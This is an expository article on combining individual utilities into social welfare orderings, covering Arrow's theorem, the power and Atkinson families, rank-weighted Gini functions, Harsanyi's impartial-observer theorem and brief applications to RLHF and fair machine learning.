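# Combining individual utilities into collective welfare: axioms, fair division and uses in AI

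## Utilities, welfare orderings and the problem of combining them

Welfare economics and social choice theory study how a group whose members want different things can arrive at a single ranking of its options. Sen (1999), in his Nobel lecture, credited the economist Kenneth Arrow with the modern form of social choice theory and described it as a general approach to evaluating and choosing among social possibilities. One branch of the subject gives each person a utility for every option, a number that is higher the better the option is for that person, and combines these numbers into a single judgment for the group. Economists have used the results to site public facilities, divide goods and measure inequality, and more recently researchers have applied them to AI systems that serve many people at once.

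The economist Hervé Moulin illustrates most of the difficulty of combining utilities with a small example in *Cardinal Welfarism*. Five people share a room with one radio, which receives five stations, a to e. Person 1 likes only a, person 2 likes only b, person 3 likes c and d, person 4 likes d and e, and person 5 likes c and e. A station is worth 1 to someone who likes it and 0 to someone who doesn't. Playing c all day gives the *utility profile* (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), which lists each person's utility from that outcome.

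Whoever controls the radio can also divide the day among stations. Playing a for half the day and b for the other half gives the utilities (½, ½, 0, 0, 0). Dividing the day works like a *lottery*, a probability distribution over outcomes, because an even chance of hearing a all day is worth as much on average as hearing it for half the day. The *feasible set* contains everything the group can bring about, which here means the five stations, silence, and every mixture of them.

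A *welfare ordering* ranks utility profiles from socially better to worse. It must be complete, meaning that it ranks any two profiles or declares them equal, and transitive, meaning that if profile u ranks no lower than v, and v no lower than w, then u ranks no lower than w. Moulin takes both requirements from the theory of individual choice. A *welfare function* represents a welfare ordering with a formula that gives each profile one number. Most orderings of interest have such a formula, but leximin, which compares the worst-off first and moves to the next worst-off only to break ties, does not. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) separate the ordering from the constraints by having a society first rank all conceivable profiles and then pick the best one that its resources allow.

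Two conditions on the ordering have wide support. Under the *Pareto principle*, the group is better off if someone gains and nobody loses. Every station therefore beats silence, since each has a listener who likes it. *Symmetry* requires that the ranking not depend on who has which utility level. Stations c, d and e please two people each, so they are equally good.

Together, symmetry and the Pareto principle can rank options that neither can rank alone. Station a gives (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). By symmetry, this is as good as (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), where only person 3 is happy. Station c gives (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), which is better by the Pareto principle because person 3 is just as happy and person 5 is happier. By transitivity, c is therefore better than a, even though person 1 is worse off under c.

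But neither condition protects anyone from a bad deal. Moulin points out that giving all of a resource to one person typically passes the Pareto test. The two conditions also leave many pairs of profiles unranked. For example, giving each station a fifth of the day yields (0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), while splitting the day among c, d and e yields (0, 0, ⅔, ⅔, ⅔). The second profile has the larger total, 2 against 1.6, but leaves two people with nothing. No reshuffling of names makes either profile at least as good as the other for everyone, so ranking them requires a further principle, and people start to disagree about which one to use.

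### Where the numbers come from

The argument for ranking *c* above *a* assumes that a utility of 1 is the same amount for person 1 and person 3. Whether that makes sense depends on what a utility number measures.

If we know only how a person ranks the options, any numbers in the right order describe her equally well, so averages of those numbers are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. An even gamble between options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 average of an even gamble between options numbered 0 and 5. Renumbering the top option as 10 doesn't change the ranking, but it raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second gamble now comes out ahead.

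Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found that they could get more information about a person's preferences from her choices among lotteries. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and we adjust the chance of Cardiff until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, the utility of Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, so it is 3/4 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

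The method extends to any number of outcomes. For each outcome, we find the gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the person considers exactly as good. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the outcome's utility. Replacing every prize in a lottery with its matching gamble turns the lottery into a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome is then the sum of the prizes' utilities, each multiplied by the prize's probability. Someone who prefers a larger chance of the best outcome therefore ranks lotteries by this sum, which is their *expected utility*. Economists call utilities measured this way *von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*.

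The argument requires her preferences to be complete and transitive. There must also be a matching gamble for every outcome (continuity), and exchanging one prize for another that she considers equally good must leave her indifferent (a consequence of independence). Philosophers have doubts about some of these conditions. Completeness requires her to be able to compare teaching two more people to read with letting two more people live to sixty, and it isn't obvious that a rational person must be able to do this. Transitivity has a well-known defence, the money pump: someone who will trade A for B, then B for C, and then pay to get from C back to A ends up where she started with less money.

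The traveller's choices don't require Amsterdam to be 0 or Cardiff to be 1. If we assign them 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok gets 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Each new number is four times the old one plus 1. In general, if u represents her preferences among lotteries in this way, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other functions do. The constant b moves the *zero* of her utility and a changes its *scale*. Her choices determine neither, but they do determine the ratios between differences in her utility. On every permitted numbering, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff.

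The free zero and scale are harmless for one person's decisions but matter a great deal with two people. Two travellers could agree on every choice among these cities and every lottery over them, even if one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other merely finds it the least bad option. Their choices alone therefore don't show that sending the first to Cardiff and the second to Bangkok does as much good in total as the reverse. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, makes a similar point about comparing one person's liking for chocolate with another's for pumpkin pie. He still uses utility functions because they are convenient, but promises to say which comparisons a given concept needs.

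### Comparing levels and comparing gains

The two main kinds of comparison between people are *level comparisons*, of who is worse off, and *gain comparisons*, of who gains or loses more from a change. Suppose Ada has utility 1 and Ben 36 in outcome x, while Ada has 9 and Ben 25 in outcome y. Ada is worse off in both outcomes, but in the move from x to y she gains 8 and Ben loses 11. Someone who wants to help whoever is worse off will compare levels and favour y, while someone who weighs gains against losses will favour x, because Ben's loss is larger than Ada's gain.

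Both comparisons depend on how one may renumber the utilities:

| Renumbering | Ada in x, y | Ben in x, y | Who is worse off | Move from x to y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 9 | 36, 25 | Ada in both | Ada +8, Ben −11 |
| Add 40 to Ada's numbers | 41, 49 | 36, 25 | Ben in both | Ada +8, Ben −11 |
| Take the square root of everyone's | 1, 3 | 6, 5 | Ada in both | Ada +2, Ben −1 |
| Multiply Ada's numbers by 10 | 10, 90 | 36, 25 | Ada in x, Ben in y | Ada +80, Ben −11 |

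Adding 40 to Ada's utilities shifts her zero, which reverses whose level is higher but leaves gains and losses unchanged. So if people share a scale but each has an arbitrary zero, only comparisons of gains and losses are meaningful. Taking the square root of everyone's utilities preserves the order of levels but makes Ada's gain larger than Ben's loss. It would also misrepresent how Ada and Ben choose among lotteries, and is legitimate only where the numbers carry no information beyond the order of levels. Multiplying Ada's utilities by 10 changes both kinds of comparison. Choices among lotteries don't determine anyone's zero or scale, so von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities alone don't support comparisons of either levels or gains between people.

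The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* generalizes this by counting a statement about utilities as meaningful if it stays true under every renumbering that preserves the information in the utilities. It also adds the *zero comparison*, a statement about whether a person is above or below some fixed point, such as a poverty line. Whether evidence could ever justify comparisons between people is an old dispute. The discussion below covers only what becomes possible if we grant them.

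### Arrow's theorem and Sen's way out

Arrow did without all comparisons between people. He looked for a rule that takes each person's ranking of the options and produces a ranking for the group, and he asked it to meet five conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group's ranking is complete and transitive.
- If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group does too.
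- How the group ranks x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that with three or more options no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting between pairs fails the second because it can produce a cycle. If one voter ranks x over y over z, another y over z over x, and a third z over x over y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. The Borda count, in which voters award points by rank, fails the fourth. In the encyclopedia's example with fifteen voters, z beats x by 52 points to 51. One voter then rearranges her list but keeps x above z, and x wins by 52 to 51, even though no voter has changed how they rank x against z.

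One way to avoid the impossibility is to give up a condition. Almost all familiar ranked-ballot voting methods for three or more options give up the fourth. Majority voting also stops producing circles if voters' preferences line up along a single left-right dimension. In 1970 Amartya Sen instead generalised the problem by letting the rule use utility functions, which can carry more information than rankings, and asked how much of that information a rule needs.

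Sen showed that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities don't avoid Arrow's impossibility, even though they record how strongly a person prefers one thing to another. The algebra in Blackorby and Bossert shows why. When a welfare ordering compares two profiles, it has just two numbers for each person. Changing the zero and scale can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order. For example, Ada's 1 and 9 can become 0 and 1, or 0 and 1,000. If the comparison must not depend on anyone's zero or scale, it can depend only on which of the two outcomes each person prefers. Arrow started with that same information, so his impossibility applies in full.

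A rule can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions if it may compare different people's utility levels, their gains, or their positions relative to a common zero. Even agreeing only on a poverty line allows a crude rule, which prefers the outcome that leaves fewer people below the line and breaks ties in a fixed way. Blackorby and Bossert consider richer information the most promising way around Arrow's result. This seems right for judging welfare, where a planner may know something about how people fare. Arrow's restriction is much more plausible in an election, where the ballots may contain only rankings. The comparisons allowed also determine which rules are possible, as the next section explains.

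### Welfarism

All of this ranks outcomes only by their utility profiles. *Welfarism* is the view that this is the right way to judge them. Endriss gives an example with four objects and three people, the third of whom is equally happy whatever she receives. One division gives her an object and produces the profile (10, 28, 25). Another gives everything to the first person and produces (40, 0, 25). A welfarist considers the third person's situation the same in both divisions, although she receives nothing in the second.

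When there are at least three options, the welfarist rules are exactly those that meet three conditions, each of which looks modest on its own. The rule must (1) handle every possible combination of utility functions, (2) rank two outcomes as equal whenever each person is equally well off in both, and (3) rank any two outcomes using only people's utilities in those two. Blackorby and Bossert emphasize the second condition most. They support it with the philosopher Robert Goodin's argument that an outcome should count as socially better only if it is better for at least one person, because otherwise society risks empty gestures. Someone who thinks a theft is bad even when it changes nobody's utility must reject this condition.

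Rights are a harder case. Sen imagined two men, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. If each man decides about his own reading, then "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it", which ranks above "Prude reads it". Yet both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto principle ranks "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it", which makes the ranking a cycle. Some critics reply that Sen models rights wrongly, and others that the men's preferences are meddlesome and should not count. At face value, though, the example is a problem for the Pareto principle itself, and so for most welfarists.

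The assumptions behind welfarism depend on how much of a person's life the utilities cover. Moulin distinguishes a "micro" version, which judges one allocation problem at a time, from a "macro" version, in which utility measures a person's happiness over a whole life and choosing a welfare ordering amounts to choosing a programme of social justice. He confines himself almost entirely to the micro version. There, utility can be as simple as the distance from a person's home to a new facility, or the vitamins she gets from a share of fruit, and comparing people is fairly straightforward, though he concedes that taste for a piece of cake has no common scale. The micro version assumes that one can measure what a person gets from this allocation separately from everything else about her.

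Moulin repeats two objections to the macro version. An outside measure of how well someone's life is going overrides that person's own view of it, and adding up happiness ignores people's responsibility for how happy they are. The philosopher John Rawls tried to avoid both problems by comparing shares of "primary goods" such as health, education and wealth. Moulin replies that somebody still has to decide how much health is worth how much wealth, and any common answer imposes one trade-off on people who would choose different ones.

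### Terms from AI

In AI, a *policy* is a system's rule for choosing actions or outputs, possibly at random, so for a given request it is a lottery over outputs. A *reward function* scores the system's behaviour numerically. Researchers who apply welfare theory to AI often represent each person's utility with a separate reward function, and a policy then yields a utility profile made up of each person's expected reward. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers usually ask people which of two model outputs is better, fit a reward function to the answers, and train the model to produce outputs that score highly. The simplest version fits a single reward function to everyone's pooled answers, and so combines their preferences before anyone has chosen a welfare function.

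## The axioms most parties share and the welfare functions they allow

The Pareto principle and symmetry don't settle whether the group should split the radio's day among all five stations or only among c, d and e. Moulin narrows the options by also requiring that people unaffected by a choice not influence it, that changing the unit of everyone's utility at once not matter, and that moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one not make things worse. Together with continuity, a technical condition, these requirements leave a family of welfare functions that differ in a single number, which sets how much priority the worse-off get. The sum rule and the Nash product belong to this family, and leximin is its limit at one end.

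### Separability

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo face two outcomes, and Cleo's utility is the same in both. *Separability* requires that the ranking of the outcomes not depend on that utility level. If society prefers the first outcome when Cleo has a utility of 0 in both, it must also prefer it when she has 20 in both.

Moulin's argument for separability is partly practical. Under a rule that violates it, a town siting a swimming pool would first have to settle exactly whose utility counts, because the happiness of people who will never swim there could change the answer. Under a separable rule, the town can include as many unaffected people as it likes without changing the answer. d’Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, also argue that the exact list of people doesn't matter as long as it includes everyone with an interest.

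Ranking outcomes only by the utility of the worst-off person isn't separable. If Cleo has 0 in both outcomes, (2, 5, 0) and (4, 4, 0) tie, but if she has 10 in both, the second ranks higher. Leximin is separable, because it breaks the tie at 0 by comparing the next-worst-off, 2 against 4.

*Continuity* requires that small enough changes in utilities never reverse a strict ranking. Leximin violates continuity. It ranks (1, 100) above (1, 2), but raising the lowest utility in the second profile by any amount, say to 1.000001, reverses the ranking.

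In the 1960s Gérard Debreu and W. M. Gorman found what these conditions imply for three or more people. If a welfare ordering is continuous, separable and symmetric and respects the Pareto principle, we can represent it with an additive welfare function,

W(u) = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ),

where g is some increasing function, the same for everyone. It is easy to see that such a function is separable: if Cleo's utility is the same in two outcomes, her term appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels.

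The proof of the harder direction measures g from society's trade-offs. Suppose that raising Ada from 1 to 4 exactly makes up for some fixed drop in Ben's utility, and that raising her from 4 to 9 makes up for the same drop. The two rises must then count equally, so g(4) − g(1) = g(9) − g(4). Separability guarantees that Cleo's utility doesn't affect these trade-offs, and that using a drop in her utility instead of Ben's would give the same equal steps. Repeating the process with smaller and smaller drops determines the rest of g.

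The theorem requires at least three people. With only two, if one has the same utility in both outcomes, the Pareto principle already settles the choice, so separability adds nothing, as d'Aspremont and Gevers point out. For two people, the rule "double the lower utility and add the higher one" meets every condition so far, but no g turns it into a sum. Its trade-off between the two people jumps wherever their utilities are equal, and an increasing g can't produce such a jump at every utility level.

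### A common scale

Separability still allows any increasing function g. *Independence of common scale* requires that multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number leave the ranking unchanged. If utility is measured in money, for example, the ranking shouldn't depend on whether we count in cents or dollars. Moulin applies the condition only to positive utilities, where zero is usually the least a person could get.

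This restricts g a great deal. Multiplying everyone's utility by λ must not change the ordering, so the sum of g(λu) has to rank profiles exactly as the sum of g(u) does. Two additive functions rank all profiles alike only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. For every λ there are therefore numbers a(λ) and b(λ) with

g(λz) = a(λ)·g(z) + b(λ).

Assume for simplicity that g has a derivative. Differentiating with respect to z removes b(λ) and gives λ·g′(λz) = a(λ)·g′(z). So multiplying a utility by λ changes the slope of g by a factor that depends only on λ, whatever utility we started from. Only powers behave like this, so g′(z) is proportional to z^(p−1) for some number p. Integrating gives three cases:

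- g(z) = z^p if p is positive
- g(z) = log z if p is 0
- g(z) = −z^p if p is negative

The minus sign in the last case keeps g increasing. For p = −1, g(z) is −1/z, which rises towards 0 as z grows.

With p = 1, W is the sum of utilities. With p = 0, it is the sum of their logarithms. This sum equals the logarithm of their product, so W ranks profiles in the same order as the Nash product. The logarithm links the cases of positive and negative p because z^p is close to 1 + p·log z when p is near zero.

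As p falls, low utilities increasingly determine W. The profile (3, 100) still ranks above (4, 4) at p = −1, but it ranks below at p = −3, where W is about −0.037 for (3, 100) and −0.031 for (4, 4). Whenever leximin ranks one profile strictly above another, the family gives the same ranking once p is low enough. Leximin itself isn't in the family because it isn't continuous.

### The transfer principle

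The remaining condition is the *transfer principle*, which goes back to the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. Under this principle, moving δ units of utility from someone better off to someone worse off doesn't make things worse, provided the total stays the same and the gap between them shrinks.

In an additive welfare function, the transfer adds g(u₁ + δ) − g(u₁) for the worse-off person and subtracts g(u₂) − g(u₂ − δ) for the better-off one. The gain is at least as large as the loss for every such transfer exactly when g is concave, meaning that its slope never increases. This rules out every power p above 1. With p = 2, two people with 5 each contribute 25 + 25 = 50, but one person with 10 and another with nothing contribute 100, so welfare would be higher if one person had everything.

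Writers differ on how strong the principle should be. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) requires only that a transfer not reduce welfare, while *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018), which applies welfare functions to automated decisions, requires that it increase welfare. The sum rule meets only the weaker version, since a transfer leaves the total unchanged. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) falls between the two. It holds that p below 1 gives a strict incentive to equalise, except around zero, and that p = 1 is acceptable as a limiting case. Someone who holds the sum rule will accept only the weak version, so the parties agree on fairly little here.

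### Atkinson's inequality aversion

The economist Anthony Atkinson used the same family to measure income inequality. Aaberge (2017) and sixteen co-authors credit his 1970 paper with radically changing how economists think about the subject, but note that Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently put forward similar ideas. Atkinson's parameter, usually written ε, equals 1 − p. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) calls it relative inequality aversion, by analogy with relative risk aversion in choices between gambles.

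A small gain to someone at level u raises W in proportion to u^(−ε). If Ben has four times as much as Ada, a small gain to Ada counts 4^ε times as much as the same gain to Ben. At ε = 1 it counts four times as much, so taking a dollar from Ben would raise W as long as more than 25 cents of it reached Ada.

Atkinson summarised a distribution by its *equally distributed equivalent*, the income that would be just as good if everyone had it. His index of inequality is 1 minus the ratio of this figure to average income, which is the share of total income that society could lose without being worse off if it divided the rest equally. With incomes of 20 for Ada and 80 for Ben, the average is 50 and the family gives:

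| ε | p | Rule | Weight on a small gain to Ada, relative to Ben | Equally distributed equivalent | Atkinson index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Sum rule | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| ½ | ½ | – | 2 | 45 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | Nash product | 4 | 40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −1 | – | 16 | 32 | 0.36 |
| Towards infinity | Towards minus infinity | Leximin | Unlimited | 20 | 0.60 |

Dalton's earlier measure was 1 minus the ratio of average utility to the utility of the average income. Sattinger (2019) points out that Atkinson's measure, unlike Dalton's, does not explicitly refer to a particular utility function. Dalton's measure also depends on where utility is set to zero, because adding a constant to the utility function changes the ratio.

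However, the same rule can have different values of ε for incomes and for utilities. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of her income. The sum rule then ranks income distributions by the sum of square roots, which corresponds to ε = ½ for incomes, even though the rule gives no priority to people with low utility. D'Aspremont and Gevers similarly point out that fully rational observers can disagree about income distributions simply because they assign people different utility functions.

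Machine learning researchers also use the equally distributed equivalent, which they call the *power mean*. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) applies this average to groups of people whom a model serves with differing accuracy. Cousins warns that minimising a measure of total harm isn't generally the same as converting errors into utilities and maximising some welfare function.

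Measuring benefits and measuring harms can rank the same two models differently. Suppose one model makes errors on 0% of cases from one group and 30% from another, while a second model makes errors on 20% of cases from each. The product of the two accuracies is 0.70 for the first model and 0.64 for the second, so the Nash product favours the first. The sum of the squared error rates is 0.09 for the first and 0.08 for the second, so minimising it favours the second. For harms, the transfer principle calls for powers above 1, such as this square, because they make larger harms count more than proportionally. Someone who wants to treat groups fairly therefore has to decide whether to measure benefits or harms, as well as which p to use.

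### The radio under each rule

Moulin's radio example does not have this ambiguity, because a person's utility is the fraction of the day she hears a station she likes. Person 1 likes only station a, person 2 likes only station b, and each of the others likes a different pair of stations from c, d and e.

An hour of c, d or e pleases two people and an hour of a or b pleases one, so the sum rule gives no time to a or b. Every way of splitting the day among c, d and e has the same total of 2, including playing c all day, which leaves person 4 with nothing.

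Leximin first maximizes the lowest utility. For everyone to have at least t, stations a and b must each play for t of the day. Persons 3, 4 and 5 need 3t between them, and each hour of c, d or e serves two of them, so these stations must play for 1.5t in total. The day is used up when 3.5t = 1, so everyone gets 2/7. Stations a and b each play for 2/7 of the day, and c, d and e for 1/7 each.

To maximise the Nash product, we can assume by symmetry that a and b each play for a fraction x of the day and the other stations for a fraction y each. Persons 1 and 2 then each have utility x and the others each have 2y, so we maximise x²·(2y)³ subject to 2x + 3y = 1. The solution is x = y = 1/5, so every station gets a fifth of the day.

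The same calculation works for any p below 1 and gives x/y = 2^(p/(p−1)). The table includes p = ½ to show a case between the sum rule and the Nash product. For the sum rule, the table shows the equal split among c, d and e.

| Rule | Share of the day for a, b, c, d, e | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | 0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | 0 | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 2 |
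| p = ½ | ⅛, ⅛, ¼, ¼, ¼ | ⅛ | ⅛ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1.75 |
| Nash product | ⅕, ⅕, ⅕, ⅕, ⅕ | ⅕ | ⅕ | ⅖ | ⅖ | ⅖ | 1.6 |
| Leximin | 2/7, 2/7, 1/7, 1/7, 1/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 |

Moulin finds the sum rule too harsh on persons 1 and 2 and leximin too soft on them. He thinks persons 3, 4 and 5 deserve some reward for being flexible, so he prefers the Nash product's answer. One could reply that these three did nothing to earn it, since their tastes just happen to overlap with other people's. Moulin would find the egalitarian solution much more attractive if each radio station carried news from a different town and people wanted news from home.

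### What each rule ignores

The three rules also need different information about utility. Endriss gives two reasons why we might want a rule to ignore some of it. If people had very different levels of utility before they met, we may want to judge only what each gains or loses now, and so ignore the zero points of their utilities. If one person counts in dollars and another in euros, we may want to ignore their scales.

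In the earlier example, Ada and Ben have utilities (1, 36) in outcome x and (9, 25) in outcome y. The table shows which outcome each rule ranks higher, and a renumbering of the utilities that reverses that ranking.

| Rule | What it ignores | What it still needs | Verdict on x and y | A renumbering that reverses the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | Each person's zero | A common scale | x, by 37 to 34 | Multiply Ada's utilities by 40: y, by 385 to 76 |
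| Nash product | Each person's scale | A fixed zero for each person | y, by 225 to 36 | Add 40 to Ada's utilities: x, by 1,476 to 1,225 |
| Leximin | Any increasing transformation applied to everyone | Comparable levels | y, since the lowest is 9 rather than 1 | Add 40 to Ada's utilities: x, since the lowest is 36 rather than 25 |

Each entry in the second column nearly singles out its rule, as the next three sections explain. Singling out leximin also requires the transfer principle, because other rules, such as one that compares the best-off first, ignore the same information.

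Whether a welfare function ignores the scale of each person's utility can matter in practice. In *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) study how much welfare a group loses when its members each pursue their own interests. They measure the loss by dividing the best achievable welfare by the welfare at the worst equilibrium, where an equilibrium is an outcome in which nobody can gain by changing only their own action. In their two-player example, tripling one player's payoffs does not change how either should play, yet the ratio rises from 3/2 to 13/8 under the sum rule. Under the Nash product it stays at 9/4. They measure each player's payoff relative to what she would get if nobody received any resources, and choosing another baseline could change the product.

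The Nash product needs a shared zero that isn't arbitrary, because moving the zero can change the ranking. Adding 100 to both Ada's and Ben's utilities makes the products 13,736 for x and 13,625 for y, so x now wins. The sum rule and leximin give the same verdicts as before. d'Aspremont and Gevers report that, with three or more people, only three kinds of separable rule respect the Pareto principle, treat people with a minimum of symmetry, and don't depend on the common zero or the common scale. These are leximin, its mirror image that starts with the best-off, and rules that prefer whichever outcome has the larger weighted sum. The transfer principle excludes the mirror image, and full symmetry makes the weights equal.

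So a separable compromise between the sum rule and leximin requires us to fix either a zero or a unit. The power family uses a zero. If we know the unit but not the zero, we can use another family from Moulin, in which each person's term is −e^(−qu) for some positive q. Adding a constant to everyone's utility multiplies all these terms by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking. As q grows, this family also approaches leximin.

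### Giving up separability

Another way to compromise is to drop separability. *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* (2020) notes that a welfare function can satisfy the transfer principle without being additive. The best-known examples are the *rank-weighted* functions, also called generalised Gini functions. They line people up from worst-off to best-off, multiply each utility by a weight for that position, and add up the results:

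W(u) = w₁·u₍₁₎ + w₂·u₍₂₎ + … + wₙ·u₍ₙ₎,

where u₍₁₎ is the lowest utility and the weights never increase from left to right. Equal weights give the sum rule. Putting all the weight on the first position ranks outcomes by the worst-off person's utility alone. In the power family a person's priority depends on her level, whereas here it depends on her place in the line.

*Comparing Income Distributions* explains that the Gini index, a standard measure of income inequality, comes from a welfare function of this kind. For two people, the lower income has a weight of ¾ and the higher income ¼. With incomes of 20 and 80, the equally distributed equivalent is 15 + 20 = 35, which is 70% of the average, so the index is 0.3. Anyone who ranks distributions by average income multiplied by 1 minus the Gini index therefore gives up separability.

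The problem appears in an example with three people, where the lowest utility gets weight 3, the middle one 2 and the highest 1. Outcome x gives Ada and Ben 8 each, and outcome y gives Ada 4 and Ben 15. If Cleo has 0 in both outcomes, x wins by 24 to 23. If she has 20 in both, y wins by 62 to 60. Cleo's utility doesn't depend on the choice, but it changes the ranking because it changes the weights on the other two. When she is the worst-off, those weights are 2 and 1, so whichever of Ada and Ben is worse off counts twice as much as the other. When she is the best-off, the weights are 3 and 2, so the worse-off of the two counts only 1.5 times as much.

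Only changes in rank cause this problem. If Cleo's utility rose from 0 to 3 in both outcomes, she would still be the worst-off, and both totals would rise by 9. Separability therefore holds among profiles in which people rank in the same order.

In return, rank-weighted functions can favour equality without a meaningful zero or unit. With weights 2 and 1, Ada and Ben's outcome y scores 43 and x scores 38. Adding 100 to everyone's utility raises both totals by 300, so y still ranks higher, whereas the same change reversed the Nash product's ranking. d'Aspremont and Gevers report that, for three or more people, rank-weighted functions are the only rules that do not depend on the common zero and scale and that satisfy the transfer principle, symmetry, continuity, the Pareto principle and the restricted form of separability. This seems to me the best reason to accept them where nobody can defend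 a particular zero.

Some also reject the requirement that Cleo be irrelevant. If inequality is about how people compare with one another, how far behind Ada is depends partly on who else is behind.

Risk gives a further reason. In an example d'Aspremont and Gevers discuss, a fair coin decides which of two twins gets a unit of utility. Under another plan, both get a unit on heads and neither does on tails. Each twin has an even chance under either plan, and averaging an additive welfare function over the toss gives g(1) + g(0) for both, whatever g is. With rank weights of 2 for the worse-off twin and 1 for the better-off, the first plan scores 1 and the second averages 1.5. Many people prefer the second plan because the twins end up equal however the coin lands. But preferring it doesn't require giving up separability, since averaging Atkinson's equally distributed equivalents, which aren't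 sums, also favours the second plan.

The radio example counts against rank weights. While persons 1 and 2 are worse off than the others, each extra minute of a or b adds the same amount to welfare. The Gini weights for five people are in the proportions 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, so a minute of a or b adds 8 on average and a minute of c, d or e adds 6. Moving time to a and b therefore raises welfare until all five people are equally well off, which is the allocation leximin selects. With much flatter weights, moving time to a and b never raises welfare, and the allocation is the same as under the sum rule. Apart from exact ties, no choice of weights selects the Nash product's equal split among the stations, so someone who shares Moulin's view of this case has a reason to keep separability and look for a defensible zero point for utility.

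## The case for maximising the sum of utilities

In some decisions, maximising total utility looks clearly right. Moulin imagines five sinking boats and a rescuer who can reach only one of them. He thinks nobody would hesitate to help the boat with the most people, which is the choice under the sum rule, even though drawing lots would give everyone the same chance of survival. He also likes the rule for siting a swimming pool. Suppose three people live along a road at kilometres 0, 2 and 10. Under the sum rule, the pool goes at 2, because moving it a kilometre in either direction lengthens two people's trips and shortens only one. The three trips add up to 10 km, against 13 km for a pool halfway along the road. But when each listener likes just one radio station, following the rule means playing the most popular station all day, which Moulin calls the tyranny of the majority.

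Cases like these don't explain why a group should add utilities rather than combine them in some other way. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out that the philosophers John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took it for granted that utilities should be added. The economist John Harsanyi argued for adding them in papers published in 1953 and 1955, starting from how people choose between lotteries.

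### An equal chance of being anyone

If a poor person recommends a distribution of income that favours the poor, an onlooker can't tell whether she is being impartial. The doubt disappears if she doesn't know whether she will be rich or poor. In 1953 Harsanyi proposed judging social arrangements as if one had an equal chance of being each member of the group. He later made explicit that the observer would take on that member's tastes as well as their circumstances.

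Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out the premises of what economists now call the impartial-observer theorem:

- The observer's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, and they cover lotteries over both what happens and who the observer will be.
- Society ranks two options as the observer would if she had an equal chance of being each person under either of them.
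- Each person's own preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, and if the observer were certain to be Ada, she would rank the options exactly as Ada does. Harsanyi called this the principle of acceptance.

Let V(x, i) be the observer's utility from being person i in outcome x. An equal chance of being each of n people is worth the average,

W(x) = [V(x, 1) + V(x, 2) + … + V(x, n)] / n.

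By the principle of acceptance, V(x, Ada) ranks lotteries just as Ada's own utility does. Two von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions that rank all lotteries alike differ only in their zero point and scale, so V(x, i) = aᵢ·uᵢ(x) + bᵢ for some positive aᵢ. The constants bᵢ are the same in every outcome, so they don't affect the ranking. The observer therefore ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities, and the weights are equal if we measure each person's utility in the observer's units.

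However, different observers can use different units. Suppose outcome x gives Ada her best result and Ben his worst, while y does the reverse. One observer rates being Ada at 10 in her best case and 4 in her worst, and being Ben at 9 in his best and 1 in his worst. The averages are then 5.5 for x and 6.5 for y. Another observer rates Ada's cases at 10 and 0 and Ben's at 6 and 4, which gives averages of 7 for x and 3 for y. Both observers accept every premise and correctly predict every choice Ada and Ben would make. They disagree about how much is at stake for Ada compared with Ben, and the theorem doesn't determine who is right.

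Impartial observers can disagree in other ways. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik objected in 1968 that an observer must have some attitude to risk, which is a personal matter. If observers may also form their own probabilities of being each person, they can weight people differently even when they agree on the units of utility. It is also hard to imagine taking on someone else's tastes completely. Mongin and Pivato doubt that an observer could know everything relevant about being Cleopatra or Shakespeare.

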